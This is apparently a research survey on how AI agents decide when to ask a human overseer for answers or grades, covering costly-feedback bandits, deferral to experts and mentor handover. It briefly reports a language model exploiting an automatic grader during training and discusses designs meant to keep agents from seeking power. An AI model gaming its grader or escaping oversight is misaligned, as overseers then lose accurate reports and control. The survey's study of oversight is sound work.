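An agent estimates the value of probing with the same model that the answer is supposed to improve. It uses the model to calculate the probability of each answer, and retrained versions of the model to estimate the benefit. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the cost of errors is hard to estimate when the model has very few labels. The agent's estimates are therefore least reliable early in deployment, when answers could help with the most decisions.

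A long horizon makes up for some overconfidence. In the daily refund example, with 100 decisions left, the agent asks under the single-question rule whenever it sees more than a 0.2% chance that it is wrong about the policy, compared with 20% under the one-step rule. But an agent that is mistakenly 99.9% sure won't ask under either rule, so it won't find out it is wrong unless someone corrects it.

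An agent can estimate the value of an answer using several predictive models instead of one. *Lifelong Learning for Acquiring the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz, 2013) uses a distribution over such models when weighing the value of new data against the cost of workers' time. The agent can then account for the chance that its preferred model is wrong, as long as one of the others is better.

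Another approach is to measure the benefit of questions directly. CLEAT, the training method that Huang and colleagues developed for language-model agents, runs the agent several times from the same point in a conversation. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in others it continues as it normally would, which may include asking questions. The question's measured value is the difference in average results between the two sets of runs. A second, smaller model learns to predict these differences and later helps the agent decide when to ask.

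This comparison also reflects how well the agent uses an answer. An agent that ignores the answer gains nothing from it, and one that misreads it may do worse than if it hadn't asked. Training changes both this skill and how well the agent manages without the answer, so the value of a question changes too. In all six of their comparisons, Huang and colleagues found that updating the predictions during training gave better average results than leaving them fixed. But the method needs a simulated user whose goal stays the same across runs, and it counts benefits only until the end of the current task.

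BusyBody's method also values only one answer at a time. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a system using such a rule may stop asking while a set of labels would still reduce the total cost, as in the missing-parcel example. The method also compares asking now only with not asking at all, which leaves out the option of waiting. If a busy user will soon be free, waiting could reduce the cost of the same question from 8 to 1. In their field study, Kapoor and Horvitz suggest delaying questions until an interruption costs less and then asking about the earlier situation. They note that the answers may become less accurate with time, so the system would have to weigh the lower query cost against the user's fading memory.

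## Planning over what future answers would teach

Computing the recursion for long-run value exactly takes too long for most problems, so researchers have tried to approximate it in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Usually a program shows the agent these rewards at no penalty. In active reinforcement learning, the agent earns a reward for every action but sees it only if it accepts a penalty, as it would if a person had to evaluate its work.

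### Paying for an evaluation

In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) define a problem in which an agent chooses an action at each step and decides whether to query the reward. Its score is the sum of all rewards, seen or unseen, minus a query cost c for each query. Their opening example is a medical trial with cheap treatments, where having doctors evaluate the outcome costs £5,000 for each additional patient. If 200 patients have shown almost no difference between two treatments, another evaluation may not be worth the money.

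Suppose the shop's agent can answer each complaint by offering a voucher or by explaining the shop's policy. A good reply scores 1 and a bad one scores 0. The agent can't tell which it has sent, but it can ask the overseer to grade a reply, which subtracts 0.5 from its score.

In the refund examples, the agent asked first and then acted on the answer. Here the agent gets the grade only after sending its reply, so the grade can improve only later decisions. Its value of information for the present decision is zero, and an agent following the one-step rule never requests a grade, however uncertain it is.

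Krueger and colleagues, who first presented the problem at a 2016 workshop, point out that it makes two simplifications. It assumes the grade arrives immediately, although keeping a person on call is itself costly. It also lets the agent request a grade only for its current action, whereas a real agent could ask about past or hypothetical ones.

### Why standard exploration methods never pay

Reinforcement learning agents often have to give up some reward to learn, for example by trying an option that looks worse than another. Standard methods handle this well when rewards are visible, but Schulze and Evans explain why several of them fail completely when the agent must accept a penalty to see its rewards.

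An optimistic agent assumes that uncertain rewards are as high as the evidence allows and plans on that assumption. An agent using Thompson sampling draws one possible world at random from its belief and plans as if that world were real. In both cases, the agent plans for a world it treats as fully known. Seeing a reward in a known world teaches the agent nothing, so the best plan never includes paying to see one. Since the agent sees no rewards, its belief about them doesn't change, and at the next step it again chooses not to pay.

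Temporal-difference learning, which scores each action by its results, fails for a different reason. Its scores leave out the benefit of being better informed later. Asking for a grade doesn't change what an action does, so taking an action and asking is always worth exactly c less than taking the same action without asking. As its scores become accurate, the agent learns not to ask about any action, including those it still needs to learn about.

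*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the problem with a corridor that has a small coin near the agent and a large one at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it pushes a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are worth the same large amount, so it always takes the nearer one without pushing the button. If rewards were visible, the agent would soon learn that the near coin was worth little and try the other.

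### When another grade looks worthless

An agent that takes later decisions into account will request its first grade, but it may then stop asking too soon. Schulze and Evans use a two-option problem of the same form as the complaints example, with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8 and a query cost of 0.5. The agent starts with the same belief about each option, with an average chance of success of 50%.

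If the overseer grades the first reply as good, the agent's estimate for that kind of reply rises to 75%. If the grade is bad, the estimate falls to 25% and the agent switches to the other kind, which it still estimates at 50%. The agent expects 62.5% of its later replies to be good, instead of 50%. With 30 complaints in all, the first grade is worth 29 × 0.125, or about 3.6, over seven times its cost. An agent that follows the single-question rule requests the first grade immediately.

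The agent then never asks for another grade. After a good first grade, the two estimates are 75% and 50%. One more good grade could raise the weaker option only to 75%, and one more bad grade could lower the stronger option only to 50%. Either result is a tie, so no single grade can improve the agent's choice. The same is true after a bad first grade. The single-question rule therefore assigns the second grade zero value, whether 10 or 10,000 complaints remain.

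With the actual success rates, the agent settles on the worse reply 20% of the time. Over 1,000 complaints, it earns about 120 less on average than it would by always using the better reply, because it avoids paying 0.5 for further grades. Planning for up to two more grades could help. After a good first grade, the agent could try the other reply and pay for a grade, then do so again only if that grade was good. Two good grades would raise that reply's estimate to 83% and reverse the choice. This plan has an expected cost of 1, including the reward the agent gives up by trying the other reply, and gains 0.031 per later complaint, so it breaks even after 32 of them.

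This is the missing-parcel problem again, and Krueger and colleagues expect it to be common. Computing the exact solution is possible only for small problems, because the number of beliefs to consider grows as n to the power 2K, where K is the number of options and n is the number of decisions. That is about 800,000 for two options and 30 decisions, and about 10⁴⁸ for six options and 10,000 decisions.

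### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Krueger and colleagues propose a shortcut. Instead of valuing the next observation, the agent estimates how many observations it would need to change its mind, and compares their total cost with what it could lose by never paying again. It pays if

c · m < α · R

Here R is the expected total loss from committing to the current favourite for all remaining decisions. The setting α, which is greater than zero, controls how readily the agent pays. The number of observations, m, is estimated from

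m = 2 · [(T + 1) · Δ]²

where T is the number of observations the agent has of a rival option and Δ is the gap between that option's estimated average reward and the favourite's. The agent uses the rival with the lowest result, rounds up and never goes below 1. The more evidence the agent already has, or the wider the gap, the more observations it takes to close it.

After one good grade in the complaints example, the rival has T = 0 and Δ = 0.25, so m is 1 and the left side is 0.5. Committing to the favourite has an expected loss of 0.078 per complaint, or about 2.3 over the remaining 29. With α = 1, this exceeds the left side, so the agent asks for a second grade, even though that grade has zero value under the single-question rule. The heuristic can also make the agent ask for too many grades, because R is the whole loss from uncertainty and a few more observations would remove only part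 of it.

Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic over 10,000 decisions, with query costs of 2 and 50. They compared it with the knowledge gradient, a rule that queried with probability 1/t at step t, and a rule that stopped querying once a standard algorithm had settled on one option. The heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance varied less with the query cost. With six options and a query cost of 2, it did slightly better than stopping at a time chosen in advance, and its results depended much less on choosing the right setting.

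They also tried tasks in which actions lead from one state to another. Some states are unavoidable, so knowing their rewards can't help the agent choose a route. One family of methods estimated the value of knowing each reward and set the number of payments for it as

N = k · E · VoI / c

where E is the number of remaining episodes (complete runs through the task) and k sets how eager the agent is to pay. These methods did best in a Y-shaped corridor where only the two end states were worth paying for. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, a method that simulated whole runs and chose the best N did better, because the value-based methods paid too often. Not paying at all also did remarkably well there when the query cost was high.

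The value-based methods asked to see the reward relatively rarely in the early episodes, even though the formula multiplies the value of asking by the number of episodes remaining. The researchers call this undesirable. To save computation, the program estimated the value from a single world drawn from the agent's belief. In many such worlds, knowing the reward wouldn't have changed the agent's plan, so the estimate was often too low. The researchers suggest that averaging over more worlds would encourage the agent to ask earlier. They describe these experiments as limited, but the result shows that a long horizon isn't enough if the agent estimates the benefit per decision badly.

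### Searching through simulated futures

Schulze and Evans try to approximate the recursion itself. They treat the agent's belief as part of its situation, so asking to see a reward moves the agent from one belief to another. If the agent doesn't see the reward, it gets a blank instead, and its belief about rewards stays the same. The agent then faces an ordinary planning problem, but one with an enormous number of possible situations.

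To search them, they adapted BAMCP, a planner that Guez, Silver and Dayan published in 2012. BAMCP builds a tree of possible futures. Before each real action, it repeats these steps many thousands of times:

1. It draws one possible world from the agent's belief and simulates the future in that world.
2. Where the tree already exists, it chooses the action with the highest estimated value plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. A paid action can lead to several branches, one for each reward the agent might see.
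3. At the edge of the tree, it adds one new point and finishes the simulation with a simple default policy. This last part is called a rollout.
4. It totals the rewards, subtracts the payments and uses the result to update the estimated value of every choice along the path.

The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. Unlike optimism or Thompson sampling, this method can account for the value of asking the overseer for a reward, because later choices in the tree can depend on the reward the agent saw. With unlimited simulations, it would find the optimal plan.

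With a limited number of simulations, the agent can get caught in what Schulze and Evans call a vicious circle. The default policy learns only from rewards that the agent has actually paid to see. At the start there are none, so the rollouts ignore simulated grades too. In the complaints example, an agent that pays for one grade and then chooses at random expects a total of 14.5 over 30 complaints, compared with 15 if it doesn't pay. An agent that used the grade would expect 18.1, but the rollouts don't include that behaviour. Paying therefore looks like a loss, so the agent doesn't pay and the default policy still has nothing to learn from.

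This happened in the experiment, where BAMCP, with 200,000 simulations per decision, almost never asked at a horizon of 30 and rarely did at 50, although the optimal agent asks immediately at both. Its rewards were closer to random choice than to the optimum. At a horizon of 30, random choice earns 15 on average and always choosing the better option earns 24. Despite its faults, the single-question rule would earn about 19.7 after the deduction for its one question.

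An approximate long-run planner can therefore ask less often than a rule that looks only one question ahead. The planner was designed to look far ahead, but in most of its simulated futures the agent didn't use what it had learned. Schulze and Evans found the same weakness when the agent could see rewards without asking. In a task where the agent had to complete one of two loops to earn a reward, BAMCP did very well with loops of four steps. Its performance fell rapidly with longer loops, and by ten steps it was no better than a simple learner that doesn't plan. The agent should have explored the less promising loop in case it could use that loop many times afterwards, but few simulations included that repeated use.

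### Making the simulations use the answers

Schulze and Evans made two changes and called the result BAMCP++. First, they gave each simulation its own copy of the default policy, which learns from the simulated grades as well as the real ones. If a simulated overseer keeps grading one kind of reply as good, the rollout chooses that kind more often, and its total then includes the benefit of asking. Second, they ran several rollouts from each new point before the search decides which actions to explore further. A single rollout is very noisy, and an unlucky one could make the search stop considering a question worth asking.

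In the two-option problem, BAMCP++ earned nearly as much as an agent that always chose the better option and paid for three grades, but only when the horizon was longer than about 15. At a horizon of 12, BAMCP++ did poorly, although the optimal agent would still pay because the first grade is worth about 1.4 by the calculation above. At 15, BAMCP++ still estimated a lower value for paying than for not paying after 100,000 simulations. Paying is worthwhile only if the agent then uses the information well, and it failed to do so in most of the simulated futures that began with a payment.

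Schulze and Evans also compared BAMCP++ with two simpler methods that don't simulate the future. First-N pays the first N times the agent takes each action in each state, and then never again. The other is a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic. The tests included 25 random tasks and two kinds of fork. In a "late fork", the agent's only real choice comes at the end, so it should pay only there. In an "early fork", the choice comes first and every later reward matters. The average totals, after subtracting payments at 0.5 each, were:

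| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing cost heuristic | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random tasks | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late fork, size 4, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late fork, size 5, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Early fork, size 4, 30 episodes | 25.9 | 22.8 | 24.5 |
| Early fork, size 5, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Late fork, size 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
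| Late fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early fork, size 4, 50 episodes | 41.2 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Early fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ did best on the random tasks and on every fork with 30 episodes. With 50 episodes, First-N won all four comparisons, and in the largest early fork it led by 10 points out of a possible 50. That task has 250 steps, but BAMCP++ still ran the same number of simulations before each one, so it covered a much smaller share of the possible futures. First-N needs no simulations, and a longer horizon gives it more time to benefit from its early queries.

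The choice of tasks also helped First-N somewhat. Every reward was either 0 or 1, and the differences between good and bad actions were rarely very small, so one value of N worked for all the tasks. If some rewards varied much more than others, an agent would need to ask about those far more often. The mind-changing cost heuristic had the advantage of being tuned separately for each kind of task, because it asked far too often with fixed settings.

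For an overseer with many similar decisions ahead, these results suggest that a simple rule that asks a set number of times at the start works better than a planner with too little computing time. In small problems, a good planner can avoid some of those questions. In a three-state problem with a late fork, BAMCP++ learned to ask only at the fork.

### What newer methods have improved

Most later work avoids the vicious circle by separating the search for information from the agent's estimates of value. In the method of Parisi and colleagues, the agent sometimes sets out to take whichever action it has tried least, whether or not it expects a reward. Asking to see rewards is one of these actions, so the agent eventually tries it. In several small tasks, including some where asking to see a reward carried a penalty of 0.2, this was the only method tested that learned the best behaviour in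 most runs. Methods that explored according to value estimates often failed because those estimates depended on rewards the agent hadn't seen.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) made this approach faster. Its agent spends some episodes trying to see rewards it has never seen and the rest earning as much as it can. It beat the earlier method on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and matched it on the other five. The researchers also proved the first limit on how many steps such an agent needs before it performs well. Their proof puts all the information-gathering episodes at the start, but the practical version spreads them out and makes them rarer over time. The agent assumes the worst about rewards that may never be visible, so it avoids actions that nobody can evaluate. The method doesn't calculate whether seeing a particular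 reward is worth what the agent gives up to see it, and the researchers leave open how to choose the best time to stop gathering information.

These methods keep a separate record for every situation, which is impossible for large problems. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, used neural networks in a simulated task with more than 10¹⁸ possible states, in which a robot waters plants. The robot could ask for monitoring at a penalty of 0.2 per step. When it used a network to predict the rewards it didn't see, it learned the task and then quickly stopped asking. When it counted unseen rewards as zero, it asked constantly, because watering a dry plant appeared to earn no reward unless it was monitored.

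Predicting unseen rewards can also lead a robot to stop asking while it still misunderstands its task. In another test, only half the room was monitored, and all the cacti, which the robot shouldn't water, were in the other half. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants. In a further test with unfamiliar plants, training 500 reward models and planning for the more pessimistic ones reduced unwanted watering, by up to a factor of five for one kind of plant.

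Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, simulated an app that encourages 42 users to exercise. The app can send a survey to find out how committed a user is, but surveys make users less responsive later. The agent learned this delayed effect and planned using its beliefs about the user. When surveys did no harm, always sending them worked best. When they did a little harm and the answers mattered for the app's next suggestion, the planning agent did best. In the settings with the most harm, never sending them worked best. (The paper's text and charts label the two levels of harm differently, and this summary follows the charts.) Gao and colleagues also note that an agent learning about fixed rewards will eventually stop measuring, while one tracking a changing state may never be able to stop. An overseer's refund policy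 is closer to a fixed reward, and whether the overseer is busy today is closer to a changing state.

What the agent asks for can matter more than how often it asks. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes an audit, which reveals a hidden fact during a task and can change the next action, from a verification, which reveals afterwards whether the task succeeded. If success depends on several hidden facts together, a verdict on the outcome correlates only weakly with the clues the agent needs to remember. For example, if each fact has a correlation of 0.6 with its own clue, a verdict that depends on three such facts has a correlation of only 0.6³, or about 0.22, with the combined clues. The number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so learning from verdicts takes about eight times as many observations as learning from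 audits. In Wang's experiments with four facts, it took 87 times as many.

Verification is still necessary when nothing else shows what the overseer counts as success, but a small amount can be enough. In one of Wang's tests, a language model learned arithmetic from an automatic grader it could exploit. Training on the grader alone reduced the model's accuracy from 82% to 32%. When a reliable check of 5% of the answers was used to correct the grader's scores, accuracy reached 98%, the same as when every answer was checked.

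In *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025), Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues studied which states to label when the budget is fixed and the agent learns from recorded data. The most useful labels kept the agent on a good path or helped it return to one after a mistake. Choosing states one at a time, by how much each new label improved the agent's results, was often close to optimal. But measuring that improvement required an evaluator who could score the trained agent after each candidate label.

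Agents that ask questions in words still rarely plan far ahead. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), an agent that can either ask a question or fire at a hidden target looks only one step ahead, which the paper reports works well in practice. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) also uses one-step methods to learn a new user's preferences. Updating the agent's belief takes little computation there, so deeper planning would be feasible. The paper leaves open whether deeper planning would do better than choosing the most informative question each time when the agent can ask only a few questions.

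## Rules that guarantee enough questions without pricing each one

An agent can also follow a rule that makes it ask often enough to learn, without estimating what each answer is worth. The designer then judges the rule by its regret, which is the total loss compared with an agent that knew the overseer's wishes from the start. Krueger and colleagues include payments for information in this total:

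Regret = the expected value of Σ (μ* − R_t + c · Q_t)

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option and R_t is the reward the agent earns at decision t. Q_t is 1 if the agent asks to see that reward and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that settles on a wrong option loses about the same amount at every decision, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

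Long-run value is an average over the agent's own belief, so a mistaken belief can make it badly wrong. The strongest regret guarantees hold whatever the truth is.

### Asking when the agent expects to be right

Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 complaints about late deliveries, each with its own right answer. As in the first refund example, a wrong decision loses 10 and a question loses 2, so asking is worthwhile if the agent predicts correctly less than 80% of the time. Its true accuracy is 70%, but it starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Each answer from the overseer settles one case and shows whether the agent had predicted it correctly.

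An agent that follows the one-step rule asks about the first three cases. There is a 34% chance that it predicts all three correctly. If it does, its estimated accuracy rises to 80% and it stops asking. It then gets no more evidence, so the estimate never changes. It loses an average of 3 per case instead of 2, which adds up to a regret of almost 10,000.

Looking ahead over a short horizon doesn't remove this risk. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) studies a series of agents that share all past data. Each plans perfectly for its own episode of a fixed number of rounds and ignores everything after it. For any fixed episode length, and in essentially every problem, the series has some chance of never learning which option is best. Average regret therefore grows in proportion to time, even though these agents see their rewards without having to ask for them. An assistant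 that counts the benefit of an answer only until the end of a session could fail in the same way, even if it remembers every session.

### What paid feedback adds to regret

The standard model for these questions is the bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. If observing rewards is free, the best achievable worst-case regret over T rounds grows as √T. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues prove in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023) that if each observation has a cost c, no method can guarantee regret below the order of c^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

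Both rates come from balancing two losses. Suppose two options differ in average reward by Δ:

- Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations. If each observation costs c, the total is c/Δ².
- Settling on the worse option without finding out loses TΔ.

The two losses are equal when Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), where each is c^(1/3) · T^(2/3). The loss is largest around this gap, because a wider gap is easier to detect and a narrower one makes choosing the worse option less harmful. When feedback is free, the agent loses only Δ each time it tries the worse option, so it loses about 1/Δ in total while telling the options apart. This equals TΔ when Δ = 1/√T, which gives a regret of √T.

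Leaving out constant factors, and with c = 1, the rates compare as follows:

| Decisions | Regret with free feedback | Regret with paid feedback | Share of decisions with a paid observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 100 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 464 | 4.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

A longer horizon therefore calls for more questions in total but a smaller share of decisions with a question.

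The simplest rule that achieves the paid rate is to ask a fixed number of questions, n, at the start. If each question costs c and the average regret per decision after n observations is at most K/√n, the total cost and regret over T decisions is at most cn + TK/√n. This bound is lowest when n = (TK/2c)^(2/3). For 1,000 customer complaints, with grades costing 0.5 each and K = 1, that means 100 grades, far more than the agent needs if one kind of reply succeeds 20% of the time and the other 80%.

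Another approach spreads the questions out. In label-efficient prediction, a program forecasts a sequence and sees the right answer only if it asks. Under a standard rule, the program tosses a weighted coin before each case to decide whether to ask. The excess error per case again shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, so balancing the losses gives the same T^(2/3). Random timing also lets the program notice if later cases differ from earlier ones.

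Tucker and colleagues propose a rule that adapts to the problem. It asks if

c ≤ (T − t) · (Φ_now − Φ_after)

where T − t is the number of decisions left and Φ is an upper limit on the regret per decision, given the observations so far. This looks like the single-question rule, but it uses the largest plausible loss instead of the expected loss. It can therefore continue asking even when no single grade could change the agent's choice, because an extra grade still narrows the range of plausible rewards.

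In tests with two options, the mind-changing cost heuristic stopped asking earlier than this rule and chose the wrong option much more often. Stopping early did less harm over short horizons or when the options were nearly equal, so neither method was always better. On records of which news articles Yahoo readers clicked, the adaptive rule did as well as a model trained on all the data, even though only the rule's score was reduced for each observation. Tucker and colleagues also tested the rule without a known horizon, by assuming a short one and doubling it whenever the agent passed it. This did not reduce performance, which is useful because the number of decisions ahead is rarely known.

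### When all the questions can come first

Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, prove that an agent can take any policy and move all its paid observations to the start without increasing expected regret. The agent simulates the policy and carries out all the rounds with paid observations first. It then picks one of the policy's remaining choices at random and repeats it until the end. This works because the average rewards never change and the agent learns nothing from unpaid rounds, so it learns the same things in either order.

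The proof doesn't cover agents that face different kinds of cases. Grading replies to today's complaints may not help the agent much with a kind of complaint that first appears next month, and the agent can't ask about that kind until it arrives.

Regret can grow much more slowly when the options differ clearly. For independent options, Schur and colleagues show that it then grows in proportion to log T, and that no method that learns reliably in every problem can do better. Their lower bound includes a term, c/Δ², for confirming that the best option is the best, where Δ is its lead over the next best. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives a method that adapts to the problem and asks in only about log T rounds.

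### Why even a reliable predictor needs log T answers

The late-delivery example differs from these bandit problems because the overseer's answer both settles the present case and teaches the agent something. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*. A language model answers each query and reports a confidence level, such as how many of its 20 sampled answers agree. The system either accepts the answer or defers the query to an expert who is always right. The model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown, and only deferring a query reveals whether the model's answer was right.

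Saketos and colleagues prove that an efficient system must collect on the order of log T expert labels even at confidence levels where it should accept the model's answer. "Efficient" means that regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the model's true accuracy. Suppose the agent handling late deliveries is right 90% of the time, so it would do best never to ask. The argument has four steps:

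1. Each question loses 2, while acting on the prediction loses 1 on average. Every question therefore adds 1 to regret.
2. Now imagine a second world that is identical except that the predictions are right slightly less than 80% of the time. There the agent should always ask, and if it stops, its regret grows in proportion to T.
3. Only the overseer's answers can distinguish the two worlds. After n answers, the chance that the second world produces a record typical of the first is about e^(−nD). D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far apart the two accuracies are, and here it is about 0.037.
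4. If the agent stops after n answers, its regret in the second world is therefore roughly proportional to T · e^(−nD). To keep this small, n has to be at least about (log T)/D.

The table shows the approximate number of questions this requires for the same losses, using natural logarithms:

| True accuracy of the predictions | Questions in 10,000 cases | Questions in 1,000,000 cases | Regret per question |
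|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 51 | 76 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 251 | 377 | 1.0 |
| 85% | 1,099 | 1,649 | 0.5 |

The formula is exact only in the limit of a very long horizon, but it shows that a hundred times as many cases require only 1.5 times as many questions. An agent whose accuracy is close to the threshold needs many more answers, but it loses less from each unnecessary question.

Saketos and colleagues propose KL-PBD, which calculates the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the answers so far and acts as though it were the true accuracy. With no answers, this value is zero, so the agent starts by asking. In the late-delivery example, it needs at least 52 correct predictions before it relies on them, while the one-step rule needs only three. If the true accuracy is 70%, the chance that KL-PBD ever stops asking by mistake is at most about 0.04%.

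In the worst case, its regret grows with √T, apart from logarithmic factors, instead of T^(2/3). This is probably because each answer also decides a case, so a question adds only the difference between asking and acting to the regret. That difference is small when the choice between them is close. An overseer's time is therefore better spent answering before the agent acts than grading afterwards, if both take the same time and teach the agent the same amount.

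Saketos and colleagues tested KL-PBD on 100,000 queries drawn from sets of mathematical and medical questions. They compared it with a greedy version that uses the average accuracy seen so far, and with a rule that takes the model's stated confidence at face value. They also tried a less cautious version of KL-PBD. Two of the nine sets of results show the range of regret:

| Rule | Medical questions, larger model | School mathematics, smaller model |
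|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 288 |
| Less cautious KL-PBD | 40 | 94 |
| Greedy version | 2,237 | 1,468 |
| Stated confidence at face value | 2,579 | 146 |

Comparing the greedy version with KL-PBD comes close to a direct test of ignoring what answers teach, because the two differ only in how they estimate accuracy. The greedy version's regret grew about tenfold when the number of queries rose from 10,000 to 100,000, while KL-PBD's grew by a factor of 1.6 to 4.4. Across 100 runs of one test, the greedy version's regret ranged from 11 to 10,658, and runs with fewer questions had higher regret.

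Caution did not always help, though. On the school mathematics questions, the smaller model's stated confidence was close to its true accuracy, so relying on that confidence worked better than KL-PBD. With only 10,000 queries, the greedy version also beat KL-PBD on some question sets, but the less cautious version did better than both.

### When the expert has a queue

In these experiments, the expert finished at most one review per round and often none, so a deferred query delayed later ones and the system had to wait for the label. When accuracies are known, the best policy is for the system to compare the expected loss from accepting the model's answer with the cost of the expert's review plus the expected future loss from a longer queue. As the queue grows, the system should accept answers that it would have sent to an idle expert.

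Ignoring the queue greatly increased regret when the expert was slow. In a test with 50,000 medical questions and a 20% chance that the expert would finish a review each round, two rules that ignored the queue kept it full 41% to 56% of the time. The better of the two had a regret of 8,605, compared with 36 for the less cautious KL-PBD. When the expert answered immediately, both had a regret of 42. The system still has to collect enough labels, but it should collect more of them while the queue is short.

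Experts may also be unavailable. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the set of available experts and their reliability change over time. The system usually takes the action with the highest score, but sometimes picks at random among its possible predictions and the available experts. Its regret grows with T^(2/3), or with √T under a further condition on the scores. It also finds out whether its own predictions were right, so questions aren't its only source of feedback.

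### Answers the agent need not follow

Most work on deferral assumes that a system uses the expert's answer unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) points out that an inaccurate answer can be valuable if its errors are predictable.

For example, suppose the overseer always estimates delivery times about five days too long, with a small random error on top. Measured by squared error, the systematic part contributes 25 and the random part 1. The agent's own forecasts have an average error of 9, and asking costs 2:

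- **Using the estimate unchanged** has a total loss of 25 + 1 + 2 = 28, so asking looks like a mistake.
- **Subtracting two days** leaves an error of three days, for a total loss of 9 + 1 + 2 = 12. Asking still looks worse than not asking.
- **Subtracting five days** has a total loss of 1 + 2 = 3, which is much better than the agent's own forecast.

An agent that judges questions by their early results may stop asking before it has learned the correction, and then it receives no more estimates to learn from. To prevent this, Montreuil and colleagues' method calculates a limit on how much of the loss could come from an unfinished correction, and favours asking while the corrected answer could still be worthwhile. Under their assumptions, regret grows no faster than √T · log T. On four sequences of test data, the method had a lower total cost than seven alternatives that used expert answers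 unchanged.

Here the system sees the true outcome after every decision, whether or not it asked. The method therefore suits questions of fact, such as when a parcel will arrive. If the question is what the overseer wants, no later outcome can show that the answer was wrong, and "correcting" it could mean overruling the overseer.

### Agents that hand over to a mentor

Some agents let a human act in their place instead of asking for an answer. The human, called a mentor, can show the agent what to do when a mistake would be permanent.

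*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, an idealized agent that interacts with a person in a closed room. It works in episodes and tries to maximize reward only within the current one. Opening the door ends its chance to earn reward, so it has no reason to seek power outside. A human mentor sometimes takes control for an episode, and is more likely to do so when the agent expects to gain more information.

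Handovers must become rarer because the agent can learn only a limited amount. Suppose the chance of a handover, p, is η times the expected information gain, up to a maximum of 1. The agent then gains an average of at least p²/η from handovers in each episode. Its total gain can't exceed its initial uncertainty, H, so the sum of p² over all episodes is at most ηH on average. If H is 10 bits and η is 1, the chance of a handover can be 50% or more in at most 40 episodes on average, and 10% or more in at most 1,000.

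The paper proves that, under its assumptions, BoMAI eventually reaches human-level intelligence without seeking outside power, while needing "rapidly diminishing oversight". It offers only informal arguments about the period before that. A later paper on the same agent, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), argues that the eventual result would be unlikely unless the whole design discouraged ambition from the beginning. Frequent early handovers also help, because the mentor is in charge for much of the period the theorem doesn't cover. Neither paper presents BoMAI as a practical system.

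*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) instead uses disagreement between models to decide how often to ask. The agent keeps several plausible models of the mentor. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. If one model gives a 90% chance that the mentor would pay a refund and another gives 70%, the agent pays with probability 70%, refuses with probability 10% and asks with probability 20%. If both models gave each action a 50% chance, the agent wouldn't ask at all, because the models' predictions would match.

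At first, the plausible models disagree widely and the agent asks often. The paper proves that questions become rarer over time. It also proves an upper bound on the probability that the agent causes events that would have been very unlikely with the mentor in charge.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut and colleagues consider irreversible mistakes. The payoff of each decision is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these chances. A mentor who avoids catastrophe with probability 99.99% at each step has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, while an agent at 99.9% has about a 37% chance. Summed over all the steps, their payoffs differ by only 0.9, a tiny regret by the standards of bandit problems. The agent therefore needs its total regret to approach zero as the horizon grows.

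The paper proves that this is possible relative to the mentor's performance, while the share of decisions on which the agent asks also falls to zero. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), describes the basic rule. The agent acts by itself if the situation is close enough to earlier ones in which it received relevant help; otherwise it asks. The designer has to set the rule's parameters according to the horizon to bring total regret towards zero.

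This agent also asks early, because nothing is familiar at the start. But it should ask whenever a new kind of situation appears, even after years of successful work. An agent that stopped asking after an initial training period would have no protection against the first dangerous case it hadn't seen before.

### Reasons to influence the overseer

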